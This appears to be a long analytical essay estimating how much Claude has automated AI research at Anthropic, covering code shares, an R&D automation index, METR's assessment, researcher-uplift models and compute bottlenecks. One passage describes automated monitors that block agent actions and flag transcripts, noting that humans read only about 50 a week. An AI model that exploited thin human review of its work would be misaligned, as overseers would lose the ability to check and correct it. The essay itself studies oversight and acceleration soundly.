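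These figures suggest that Claude's share rose mainly because Claude added code to what people were already writing. Suppose an engineer merged 100 lines a day in 2024 and wrote 97 of them by hand. At eight times the output, with 80% of it from Claude, the engineer would now merge 800 lines a day, 640 of them by Claude and 160 not. If Claude's true share were 90%, there would still be 80 other lines, not much less than 97. People's own coding has probably fallen further than this, since some of those other lines are automatic or really Claude's, and one employee said that it had been about five months "since I last wrote any code myself". But most of Claude's 640 lines cannot have replaced human ones, just as most of the 30,000 answers in Jones's talk could not have.

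Some of the extra code does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that together reduced one type of error a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them.

### The work that Claude leads

The share of code doesn't show who directed the work. If one engineer explains every step to Claude and another gives it a one-sentence goal, Claude gets credit for all of the code in both cases. Anthropic's second measure, its R&D automation index, is meant to distinguish these cases. It uses Epoch AI's scale of automation, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy).

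IT之家 gives the most detailed figures, for August 2026:

| How the work is done | Share of Anthropic's AI research and development |
|---|---|
| AI is fully autonomous | None of the work measured |
| AI leads | About 26% |
| AI collaborates | At least 64% |
| AI only assists, or plays no part | Under 10% |

The third row follows from the other figures, because Anthropic rated more than 90% of the work as "AI collaborates" or above. In February, Claude led less than 1% of the work.

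To build the index, Anthropic collected about 15,000 model development tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents. It sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail, 378 of them at the narrowest level. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated how automated it was.

Using Claude as both investigator and rater is an obvious weakness, because the two copies may share blind spots and the second might miss the first one's mistakes. Written records could also understate people's part in the work, because an agent logs everything it does, while a researcher may change the direction of a project in a conversation that nobody writes down. People could check the ratings with fairly little effort by rating a few hundred of the tasks themselves. Anthropic also plans to let outside evaluators from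 several organizations work inside the company and monitor measures like this one.

The rise from under 1% to 26% may also look more sudden than the change in the work was, because a category counts as AI-led only once it passes a threshold. If many categories were just below the threshold in February, a modest improvement in Claude could have carried them over it by August. This would fit the gradual "rising tides" that Mertens and colleagues found. In August, categories at the "AI collaborates" level made up most of the work, so further jumps are possible, but the index doesn't show how close those categories are to the threshold.

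AI has also taken over part of the supervision. One automated system checks what Anthropic's agents are about to do and blocks dangerous actions. In August it checked more than a billion decisions and blocked about 0.002% of them. Another reviews finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look, and people see the 50 or so most urgent. Employees also look at the results of the tasks they assign, so human supervision goes beyond these 50 transcripts. Still, people may read very little of the work when "AI leads and people supervise".

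### How fast the curves are rising

We can calculate a takeover time from any two points on a logistic curve. We multiply the time between the points by ln 81, then divide by the natural logarithm of the factor by which the ratio of AI's share to the remaining share grew. For code, "low single digits" could mean an AI share of 3%.

| Measure | Points used | Growth in the ratio | Takeover time |
|---|---|---|---|
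| Merged code that Claude wrote | 3% to 80% in 15 months | 129-fold | 13.6 months |
| Research and development that Claude led | 1% to 26% in 6 months | 35-fold | 7.4 months |

The takeover times depend somewhat on the starting shares. The first is 11 months if Claude wrote 1% of the code at the start, and about 15 months if it wrote 5%. For the second measure, Anthropic said only that the starting share was below 1%. A starting share of 0.5% would give a takeover time of about six months.

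Both are far shorter than the 32 years that tractors took, and shorter than the three years that California's tomato harvesters took. But the takeover of code looks less exceptional when measured by how far the price fell. Estimates that the price of AI falls 5- to 13-fold a year imply a 6- to 18-fold drop over 13.6 months, while tractor work needed to become only about 2.2 times cheaper relative to horse work. The comparison is rough because the cost of checking code surely fell much less than the price of the model.

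A better explanation for the speed is that Claude was becoming good enough for more of the work, as its rising success rate on open-ended coding tasks suggests. These takeover times therefore reflect both how quickly crossover spread from one task to the next and how long staff waited after crossover to use Claude. That wait must have been short for many tasks, because the whole change took so little time. With the same staff but slower progress in the models, the curve would have been much flatter.

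The most serious problem with a two-point fit is that it assumes where the curve will end. For any ceiling above 26%, there is a logistic curve that passes exactly through both of the AI-led figures:

| Assumed ceiling | Time from 10% to 90% of the ceiling | Share that Claude would lead in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 7.4 months | 79% |
| 50% | 6.6 months | 47% |
| 30% | 5.0 months | 30% |

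So the curve could keep rising until it covers nearly all of the work, or most of its rise could already be over. If the ceiling is 100%, Claude would have led half of Anthropic's research and development by early October. That seems too fast, given how poorly models did on Epoch AI's own research tasks in October and November. The writer Benjamin Todd's slower extrapolation of the same data, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, has Claude leading the research by mid-2027.

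Anthropic intends to publish the measures regularly, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026). An end-of-year figure would help distinguish between the first and third rows of the table. It might not reveal the final ceiling, because a better model can raise that ceiling. Even hybrid corn eventually passed many of the ceilings that Griliches estimated.

The code figure is less likely to mislead, because the share is already above 80%. But even if it reached 100%, people would only have stopped writing code. They could still choose what to build, explain it to Claude and decide whether to use the result.

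### METR's assessment

If AI has taken over this much of the work, the models should be improving faster. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR tested this with unusually good access to Anthropic. From August 12 to October 29, METR had a small team inside the company, equivalent to roughly two and a half full-time staff. The team interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens for the work.

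METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

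Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests this may be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. If the earlier figures were too low, Anthropic's recent acceleration would look larger than it was, which is why the 1.4 estimate should be taken seriously.

The result also depends on unreleased models. Mowshowitz points out that with public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise continued at its old rate. He thinks the internal models rule this out. They also raised the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic document, to 1.9. People outside the company cannot test these models, so the strongest part of the public case is hard to check.

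METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. If Anthropic is progressing twice as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, Anthropic would progress at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI. AI would then be multiplying Anthropic's speed by about 1.7, not 2.

Other causes probably mattered more at first. METR thinks they influenced the acceleration in late 2025, and Anthropic, after interviewing the people involved, attributed the gains it could identify in Mythos Preview to human research. A burst of good human ideas could therefore have started the acceleration, and AI could have sustained it. The two contributions would be very hard to separate with only a year of data.

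It is also unclear how much the acceleration applies outside benchmarks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models. METR's own tests may not settle this soon. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes from evaluations of public models that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

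Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including its reasons for attributing the acceleration to AI. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic describes the redactions as an attempt to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions about risk and to disclose that Anthropic had redacted something. It adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organizations were quite uncertain about it. Outsiders therefore have to take the 80% figure largely on trust, as an informed judgment.

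### The August risk report

METR also had access to a private version of the risk report Anthropic published in August. In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the private version was less definite, with a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

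The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at 2. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. None of these estimates is precise enough to tell 1.97 from 2.

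In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, read the evidence as showing that Anthropic had crossed it. On November 10, in an amended filing for its planned share sale, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. It based this on the progress it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

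### How much more each researcher gets done

*Researcher uplift* is the factor by which AI multiplies a researcher's effective output. It could be much larger than the overall acceleration, because research labor is only one of the things that improve a model. Cotra estimates it in three steps.

Models improve because companies train them with more computing power and researchers find better methods. If each used to contribute half of the progress, and training compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. If methods used to contribute two-thirds, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra widens the range to between two and three times because the size and cause of the acceleration are uncertain.

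Finding better methods takes both labor and R&D compute. Cotra assumes that the two are equally important, so that

speed of finding methods ∝ √(research labor × R&D compute)

If R&D compute grows no faster than before, doubling the pace of research takes four times the labor, and tripling it takes nine times.

The third step accounts for the easiest ideas running out sooner. Laboratories used to make up for this by hiring, but their human workforce is still growing at roughly its old rate, so the uplift from AI has to keep rising to maintain the faster pace. Cotra guesses that after several months at that pace, the uplift is now about tenfold. This would be like giving every researcher ten days for each day that passes outside the laboratory, which is worth more than replacing each researcher with a team of ten, because the team would have to coordinate.

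The second step squares the speedup, so small differences at the start become very large. If we again assume that methods used to contribute half of the progress, and attribute all of the acceleration to AI, METR's lower estimate of 1.4 implies an uplift of only about 3, even before the third step. An acceleration of 3, which METR would not have found surprising, implies an uplift of 25.

Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12, which is close to Cotra's estimate but only weakly confirms it. In March, 130 employees on Anthropic's research teams gave a median estimate of four with Mythos Preview, and Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. METR has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR thought the staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because the sample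 was small and people rarely answer such questions in a calibrated way.

The work that Claude leads is also unlikely to produce a tenfold uplift. If this 26% now took people no time and everything else took as long as before, researchers would get only 1.35 times as much done. To reach ten, they would have to finish the other 74% in about a seventh of the time it used to take. That may be possible for writing code, but it is hard to believe for interpreting results or choosing the next experiment. The index and the tenfold estimate could both be right if AI has enormously sped up the work on which it only "collaborates". Otherwise the uplift is probably less than tenfold, and AI's share of the acceleration may be smaller too.

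### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Few comparable public figures exist for Anthropic's main competitors. Alphabet reported in 2026 that AI generated 50% of new code at Google. This is well below Anthropic's 80%, but it covers all of Google, where most engineers don't build AI models, so it may understate the share at Google DeepMind. The two companies may also count differently. OpenAI's rapidly rising internal spending on AI coding suggests heavy use, but spending doesn't measure what share of the work AI does or leads.

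*My picture of the present in AI* offers an outsider's guess about all three companies. It puts Anthropic ahead of OpenAI because Anthropic's internal models seem to speed up engineering more and its staff seem better at using them. It puts Google DeepMind well behind because its models were substantially worse at coding and at working as agents. That ranking could be wrong if, as the essay mentions, most people at Google DeepMind use Anthropic's models under a computing deal, and a single good model could also make it out of date.

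The same essay estimates that AI makes engineering about 1.6 times as fast but overall AI progress only about 1.15 times as fast. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had similarly expected a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Mowshowitz. METR's finding therefore surprised some well-informed people, including many at METR. Part of the gap may come from information only Anthropic had. Anthropic could also be unusual, so it would be risky to assume that research at OpenAI or Google DeepMind has sped up as much.

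### Whether laboratories employ fewer researchers

There is no good public evidence that AI has shrunk the research staff at any of the three companies. METR studied Anthropic's headcount data, and Cotra assumes in a calculation that the human workforce is still growing at about its old rate. That assumption would be odd if Anthropic had begun large cuts, though it is not a count of employees.

Hiring more researchers would also make economic sense. If AI makes each researcher four times as productive, a laboratory could do the same research with a quarter of the people, or six times as much research with one and a half times as many. Anthropic seems closer to the second case, since it describes a rapid increase in new ideas and tools, far more than its staff can pursue. Employment in cotton, steel and cars also grew as productivity rose in the early decades of those industries.

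Total headcount might not show a change in whom the laboratories hire. Claude is best at tasks that someone else has specified, which Anthropic's junior employees used to spend much of their time on. The first sign of a change would probably be fewer junior recruits, as with the fall in horse breeding. Figures on new hires by seniority and type of work would be more useful than the total, especially if a laboratory also reported how many people had moved from research to supervising agents.

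## What AI research still needs besides cheap AI labor

If AI speeds up half of a researcher's work and leaves the other half alone, it can never double the researcher's total speed. Computer scientists call this *Amdahl's law*, after Gene Amdahl, who argued in the 1960s that adding processors to a computer helps less than people expect because some steps still have to run one after another. As a formula,

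total speedup = 1 ÷ (share left alone + share sped up ÷ speedup of that share)

If AI makes half of the work ten times as fast, the whole job gets done about 1.8 times as fast. If AI makes that half instantaneous, the whole job gets done twice as fast. For researchers to work ten times as fast overall, as Cotra guesses they now do at Anthropic, AI would have to speed up the tasks that used to take more than 90% of their time.

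But Amdahl's law assumes that people keep doing their tasks in the same proportions. A researcher who can get code almost free might test five versions of an idea instead of thinking hard about which one is best. The extra code then replaces some of the thinking, so the work can speed up more than the law suggests. How much more depends on σ, this time measured between coding and the rest of the job.

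### What eight times as much code implies

In July 2026, Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, used Anthropic's eightfold rise in code per person to estimate how much AI raises researchers' productivity. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion.

The model has two inputs, code and everything else a researcher produces, and researchers divide their time between them so as to get the most research done. This links three quantities:

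M = A^σ × U^(1 − σ)

M is the ratio of code output now to code output before AI, A is how many times faster people now produce code per hour, and U is the uplift. A second equation gives the uplift from the share of time, b, that researchers spent on coding before AI:

U = (b × A^(σ − 1) + 1 − b)^(1 ÷ (σ − 1))

Kwa sets M at 8 and b at one half, and assumes that AI gives no help at all outside coding. If σ is 1, the first equation reduces to M = A and the second to U = A^b, so the uplift is the square root of 8, or about 2.8. Kwa's results for other values of σ are surprisingly similar:

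| σ between code and other work | Coding speedup (A) | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift (U) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 | 3.5% | 2.6 |
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.8 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.9 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.1 |

If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers have little use for more of it. They would produce eight times as much only if coding had become extremely fast, which would also free nearly all their coding time for other work. If code is a good substitute, they shift most of their time into coding, so a much smaller speedup would explain the same output, and the two effects nearly cancel.

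Amdahl's law is the case where σ is zero, and the code data seem to rule it out. If researchers needed code and other work in fixed proportions, they could do only twice as much of the other work even if code took no time to write, so they would need at most twice as much code. Kwa also doubts that σ is below 0.5, because researchers would then have to be coding more than 23 times as fast while spending less than 17% of their time coding.

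The estimate is stable partly by luck, because the two effects cancel almost exactly only when code output has risen about 7.4-fold. If it had risen 20-fold, the same equations would give an uplift of 3.4, 4.5 or 6.0 for σ of 0.5, 1 or 2. Even now, the share of time spent on coding matters much more than σ. Kwa chose one half because it was roughly the median of the values that people Kwa asked found reasonable. With σ at 1, a share of 30% would give an uplift of 1.9 and a share of 70% would give 4.3.

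### Wordy code, marginal code and wasted time

The more serious doubts are about the value of the extra code. AI may use more lines to do the same thing. In a trial METR ran in early 2025, ten developers wrote about 1.8 times as many lines (margin of error 1.2 to 2.6) on tasks where they could use AI as on tasks where they couldn't. If Anthropic's code is wordier by the same factor, its real output has risen 4.4-fold, and the simple model gives an uplift of 2.1.

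Kwa doubts that wordiness explains much more than that. At the end of 2025, when AI already wrote most of the code at Anthropic, output per person was 2.5 times its old level. It rose to 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. Newer models do not seem much wordier than those of late 2025, so most of the later rise must have another cause.

Some of that later code may be barely useful. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool that diagrams how a project's tasks depend on each other, and a complete redo of a project's statistics for one sanity check. People would not have written these by hand. A version of the model in which AI speeds up low-stakes code much more than high-stakes code gives an uplift of 2.3 to 2.7.

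Researchers may also spend their time badly. The equations treat the time people spend coding as evidence that coding is worth it, but directing an agent can be more fun than thinking about a confusing result. In METR's trial, developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. This objection also weakens the case against strict complements, because people could produce eight times as much code without a good use for it.

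None of these problems brings the uplift below 2 by itself, but together they could. If the code is 1.5 times as wordy and half of what remains is nearly worthless, real output has risen only 2.7-fold and the uplift is 1.6. But AI surely helps with more than code, and if it makes the rest of the work 1.3 times as fast, Kwa's 2.8 becomes 3.2. Kwa's central estimate, after weighing all this, is an uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents alone.

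That is far below Cotra's guess of ten for November. In this model, with σ at 1, researchers would have to write 100 times as much code to get a tenfold uplift from code alone. If code output stayed at eight times its old level, AI would have to make everything else they do about 12 times as fast. Models improved between July and November, but probably not by enough to close that gap.

An experiment could avoid most of these assumptions. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours of active work to make a training script run faster, each using one of two randomly assigned Claude models. Those with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8. This measurement is unusually clean, but it compares two models, not AI with no AI. Participants were also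 given the task and the score, so the pilot left out much of the work that AI does worst.

### Ideas need chips to test them

Making researchers faster does not speed up research by the same factor, because researchers also need R&D compute. Denain and Wu, writing for Epoch AI, describe the final training run as the last step in a long and expensive exploration. Before that run, companies use chips to run experiments at several scales, generate artificial training data, and train models they never release.

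Ryan Greenblatt proposed a simple equation for how the two inputs combine, which others have since borrowed:

research progress ∝ (research labor)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

The exponents add up to 1, so doubling both inputs doubles progress. Doubling progress with labor alone takes about 3.5 times as much labor (2^(1 ÷ 0.55)). By this equation, Kwa's uplift of 2.8 would make progress 1.8 times as fast, and a fourfold uplift would make it more than twice as fast. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt thought it very unlikely that the models were giving Anthropic a fourfold uplift.

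Together, the two models explain how *My picture of the present in AI* can estimate a speedup of 1.6 for engineering but only 1.15 for overall progress. If engineering is half of research labor, a speedup of 1.6 gives an uplift of about 1.26. Raising that to the power 0.55 gives 1.14.

Rapid growth in compute can offset some of this. Kwa assumes compute triples each year, which by itself raises research effort 1.6-fold. If compute instead grew eightfold over two years while uplift reached 3.5, progress would be about five times as fast, before accounting for ideas becoming harder to find.

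### How much of the speedup belongs to compute

METR attributes about 80% of Anthropic's acceleration to AI. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that the true share is below half. METR had ruled out faster growth in *training* compute as the cause, but R&D compute is a different quantity.

Suppose AI makes each researcher three times as productive. With the same chips, progress would be 1.8 times as fast under Greenblatt's equation. But researchers would also have three times as many ideas ready to test, so each chip would be worth more, and a sensible company would give them more chips. If an extra chip always costs the same, the best choice is to triple R&D compute too, and progress would then be three times as fast. On a log scale, labor accounts for 55% of that gain and compute for 45%. Applying this split to METR's 80% attributes 44% of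 the acceleration to AI and 36% to compute, leaving 20% for other causes.

The assumption about cost is the weak point. A laboratory gets extra R&D compute by buying chips in a tight market or by diverting them from customers and training runs, and each further batch probably costs more than the last. If so, the company would add fewer chips, and AI would account for more of the acceleration. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, reports that AI's share reaches 80% only if this marginal cost rises about 2.5-fold with every doubling of R&D compute. Greenblatt's equation gives the same result if the 80% means AI's share of the combined contribution of AI and compute, in which case AI's share of the whole acceleration would be 64%.

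Such a steep rise is possible when chips are scarce, though it would be surprising at a company whose total compute spending is growing fourfold a year. Anthropic might also have been slow to move its chips. According to Barlark, Tadepalli finds this hard to believe, because who gets the compute is one of the main things such companies argue about. Anthropic staff interviewed by METR also described trying many more experiments at once, and one said ideas and compute were now the only bottlenecks.

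Part of the disagreement is about whether to credit AI with the gains from extra chips. If Anthropic added the chips only because AI had given it more to test, then without AI it would have had neither the extra ideas nor the extra experiments, and METR could reasonably credit AI with both. Tadepalli's smaller figure is an estimate of how much faster research would have become if AI had improved but R&D compute had stayed on its old path. That estimate is more useful for predicting what happens when chips run short, or for deciding whether a government could slow AI research by limiting them.

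Tadepalli's argument also makes Cotra's estimate look high. She arrived at four to nine times the labor by assuming that R&D compute had grown no faster than before. If compute rises in step with labor, two to three times the labor is enough to double or triple the pace of research. This is much closer to Kwa's figure, though it would be higher with Cotra's allowance for the easiest ideas running out.

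METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, according to Lorica. That fits Tadepalli's account, as long as Anthropic can keep finding chips. Records of Anthropic's R&D compute before and after the acceleration would largely settle the matter. In September, Anthropic made compute allocation one of the three measurements it reports publicly, so a series of these figures may eventually show whether experiments received more compute.

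### Can better researchers make up for fewer chips?

Greenblatt's equation sets σ between labor and compute at exactly 1. At that value, enough extra labor can always make up for a lack of chips, though at a worsening rate. If σ is lower, progress reaches a ceiling that no amount of cheap AI labor can raise. Keeping the same weights and holding R&D compute fixed, the speed of progress would change as follows:

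| σ between labor and compute | With 10 times the labor | With 100 times the labor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 (no gain) | 1 (no gain) |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 3.5 | 12.6 |
| 2.58 | 5.1 | 41 |

The last value comes from *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025), the only direct attempt to measure σ at leading laboratories. Whitfill and Wu collected figures on staff, wages, compute and chip prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, compute became much cheaper relative to wages. If laboratories responded by using far more compute per employee, compute and labor are probably good substitutes.

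They did, and the estimate of σ was 2.58. But a given amount of compute may be less useful than it used to be, because researchers need larger experiments to learn anything useful about larger models. Whitfill and Wu therefore repeated the analysis with compute measured in experiments the size of a leading model's training run. These runs grew so fast that the price of an experiment rose faster than wages, yet the laboratories still spent a growing share of their money on compute. They seem to have needed the experiments regardless of price. The new estimate of σ was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that compute and researchers are perfect complements.

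So the same 27 yearly observations can lead to either the top row of the table or the bottom one. Whitfill and Wu do not claim to know which is right. The second estimate rests on weaker data, because they had to assume that R&D compute was always a third of training compute, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption keeps the number of full-size experiments constant, and they warn that the estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed. The assumption also fits poorly with Denain and Wu's view that developing a model costs much more than its final training run.

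The most important factor is how well small experiments predict full-scale results. If tests at a thousandth of full scale are reliable, a laboratory can run a thousand of them with the chips needed for one full-scale run. Whitfill and Wu treat this benefit as fixed, but AI that was better than people at designing small tests, or at extrapolating from them, would make compute less of a constraint. Small experiments can mislead, however, as when one of the Claude agents' training methods failed to transfer to a production model.

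Even if σ is high, some experiments take time that extra labor cannot remove. A training run that needs three weeks on the available chips takes that long whether a person or an AI system starts it.

### Review and choosing what to run

People read code about as fast as they always have. An engineer who used to spend an hour a day reviewing colleagues' changes would need eight hours to read eight times as much code with the same care. Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck, and treats this as an example of Amdahl's law.

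The company can remove the delay by giving more of the review to Claude, which already reads every proposed change, or by having people read less. Either way, people would understand less about the code. Review therefore keeps people involved only while they catch enough serious mistakes to justify the wait, or while the company wants a person to approve changes for another reason.

Programmers outside the laboratories have a similar problem turning code into finished products. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match. If releases measure useful output, a 2.8-fold rise in code produced a 1.3-fold rise in results. Kwa's model, with σ at 1, would predict this if coding were about a quarter of the work. With the same share, Anthropic's eightfold rise would imply an uplift of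 1.7 instead of 2.8.

This comparison is rough. The 180% figure is the top of a range, one release can contain far more than another, and a research laboratory can benefit from an experiment it never releases. But releases are closer to results than lines of code are, and the study strengthens the suspicion that much of the new code adds little.

Choosing among experiments is harder to hand over to AI than reading code. Running an experiment now takes Anthropic's staff almost no time but still uses chips, so the choice of experiments matters more. Suppose a laboratory has 200 ideas, one in ten of them good, and enough chips to test 20. Picking at random finds two good ideas on average. A researcher who picks a good idea one time in five finds four, which random picking would need twice the chips to match.

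A shortage of compute can therefore make good judgment more valuable, and for now the best judgment usually comes from people. People keep this advantage only as long as they choose next steps better than the models do, and Anthropic's test of this gave mixed evidence.

Anthropic also argues that the need for good judgment may slow progress less than researchers like to think. Ideas as important as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrive years apart. In between, researchers mostly make something larger, see what breaks and fix it, which is work that Claude does well. Even if Claude never develops good judgment, each person could direct much more of this work than before. People would still be needed, but fewer of them might be enough for a given amount of research.

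### Weak links and O-rings

Economists have built more general models of what happens when machines take over some tasks and people keep the rest. In the *weak-links* model of Jones and Tonetti (2026), machines can automate tasks in producing both goods and ideas, but the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is below 1. Growth is then slower because labor, which improves slowly, still does some of the tasks, according to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a study of AI and innovation that reviews this literature.

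How tightly a weak link binds depends on how much of the work is left. Kwa's second equation gives the highest possible uplift when AI does some share of the work instantly and at no cost, if chips and everything else are plentiful:

| Share of the old work that AI does | Highest uplift if σ = 0 | Highest uplift if σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 4 |
| 90% | 10 | 100 |
| 99% | 100 | 10,000 |

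Only AI taking over more tasks can raise these limits, not making it cheaper at the tasks it already does. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates the two effects in a model of AI research where better technology makes each unit of AI work more productive and also shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. Whether bottlenecks last therefore depends largely on how fast that share shrinks. *Bridging Distant Ideas* cites work by Davidson and colleagues (2026) in which growth can become explosive despite bottlenecks if automation spreads to new tasks quickly enough.

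In Gans and Goldfarb's *O-ring* model of automation, the qualities of the tasks multiply, so one bad step can ruin the whole product. The model is named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. If an AI system does each of a project's ten steps correctly 90% of the time and nobody catches its errors, the project succeeds only about 35% of the time.

In this model, automating one task also changes how well people do the others. Suppose a researcher has two tasks, and the quality of each is proportional to the time spent on it. If the researcher splits their time equally, each task has a quality of one half, and the product of the two is one quarter. If a machine takes over the first task, the researcher can spend all their time on the second and raise its quality to 1. The product then equals the machine's quality, so, ignoring cost, the machine is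 worth using on the first task if its quality is above one quarter. To be worth using on the second task as well, it needs a quality above 1, because the researcher now works on that task full time.

The last human task can therefore be much harder to automate than the first, even if the two looked equally hard at the start. Current benchmarks could be misleading if they compare AI with researchers who divide their attention among many tasks. Someone freed from coding may become considerably better at choosing experiments, and may be paid more for it. At AT&T, automating only one of several linked tasks could raise costs. A laboratory may likewise do better to automate several steps together or not at all.

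This complementarity protects people while they do some steps better than AI, but it gives a laboratory a reason to replace them once AI is better at every step. If AI does nine steps of a project almost perfectly and could do the tenth slightly better than a person, leaving the tenth to the person lowers the quality of the whole project.

### Shortages that AI researchers would share

Something AI research needs will keep people in the development loop only if people supply it and AI cannot supply it well enough. If a laboratory could replace all its researchers with equally good AI systems, it would no longer be short of judgment or trustworthy review, but any shortage of chips, electricity or useful training data would remain, because AI researchers need these as much as human ones do.

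Chips differ from the others because AI researchers also run on them. A chip that is running an agent can't be used for an experiment, whereas a human researcher needs chips only for experiments. If compute became very scarce, people could therefore become cheaper again for some tasks. For ordinary programming, the price of compute would have to rise a long way first. METR found that the tokens used in successful runs cost about 3% of what a person would. Even if half of all attempts failed, tokens could become ten times as expensive and still cost less than the person, not counting the cost of checking the work.

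Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, similarly distinguish between research that AI could do alone at the same cost as people and research that it does do alone. They separate both from a *self-sustaining acceleration*, in which better AI keeps speeding up AI progress without growth in chips or staff. They roughly calculate that this requires each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Since the launch of coding agents, the figure has been about 9%, though it seems to be rising. Replacing every researcher would not guarantee that it reached 15%, because ideas could still get harder to find and a shortage of chips could still delay experiments. A laboratory that no longer needed human researchers could therefore still have to buy more compute every year to keep improving its models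 at the same rate.

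## From crossover to human exit: applying the delays to AI laboratories

A shortage of chips can slow AI research, but it does not by itself keep people in the work. The historical cases suggest seven delays that might, though some of them barely exist in an AI laboratory:

| Cause of delay | Earlier example | In an AI laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| The new technology cannot yet do part of the job | Tractors in corn fields before the Farmall | Shortened |
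| Some users gain much less than others | Small mills and small telephone exchanges | Shortened |
| Owners have already paid for the old equipment | Dams and millponds | Absent |
| The work needs reorganising | Factories with line shafts | Shortened |
| Workers accept lower pay | Handloom weavers | Absent |
| Cheaper production raises demand | Cotton mills in the nineteenth century | Intact |
| People stay because of distrust or rules | Elevator operators | Intact |

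### Equipment and pay

A laboratory has almost nothing to scrap when a model takes over a researcher's work, because salaries are a running cost and a new model can usually run on the same chips as the old one. In Salter's terms, laboratories are much closer to California's tomato growers, who switched to machines in about three years, than to the owners of water mills.

Laboratories also invent the technology they adopt, so they can use a model before its release and train the next one to fix the problems they find. This may speed up adoption less than it seems to. AT&T made its own switches, but still took 59 years to go from introducing its first dial telephones to closing its last manual exchange.

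Researchers could not hold off AI for long by accepting lower pay. If the price of AI keeps falling 5- to 13-fold a year, halving their pay would delay crossover by only three to five months. Even this short delay would apply only to tasks where the model's price determines whether it replaces a researcher.

More expensive chips, like a pay cut, would make people cheaper relative to AI. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reported earlier in 2026 that the price of renting AI chips had risen 30% in four months, after historically falling about 30% a year. But an H100, a widely used chip, still rented for about $2 an hour, and Todd estimated that it could run about ten AI workers at the level of GPT-5. That is 20 cents per worker-hour, so the price would have to rise 250-fold to match a typical American office wage of $50 an hour. The comparison holds only for work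 that GPT-5 could do, which excludes most of a researcher's job.

### Quality and differences among users

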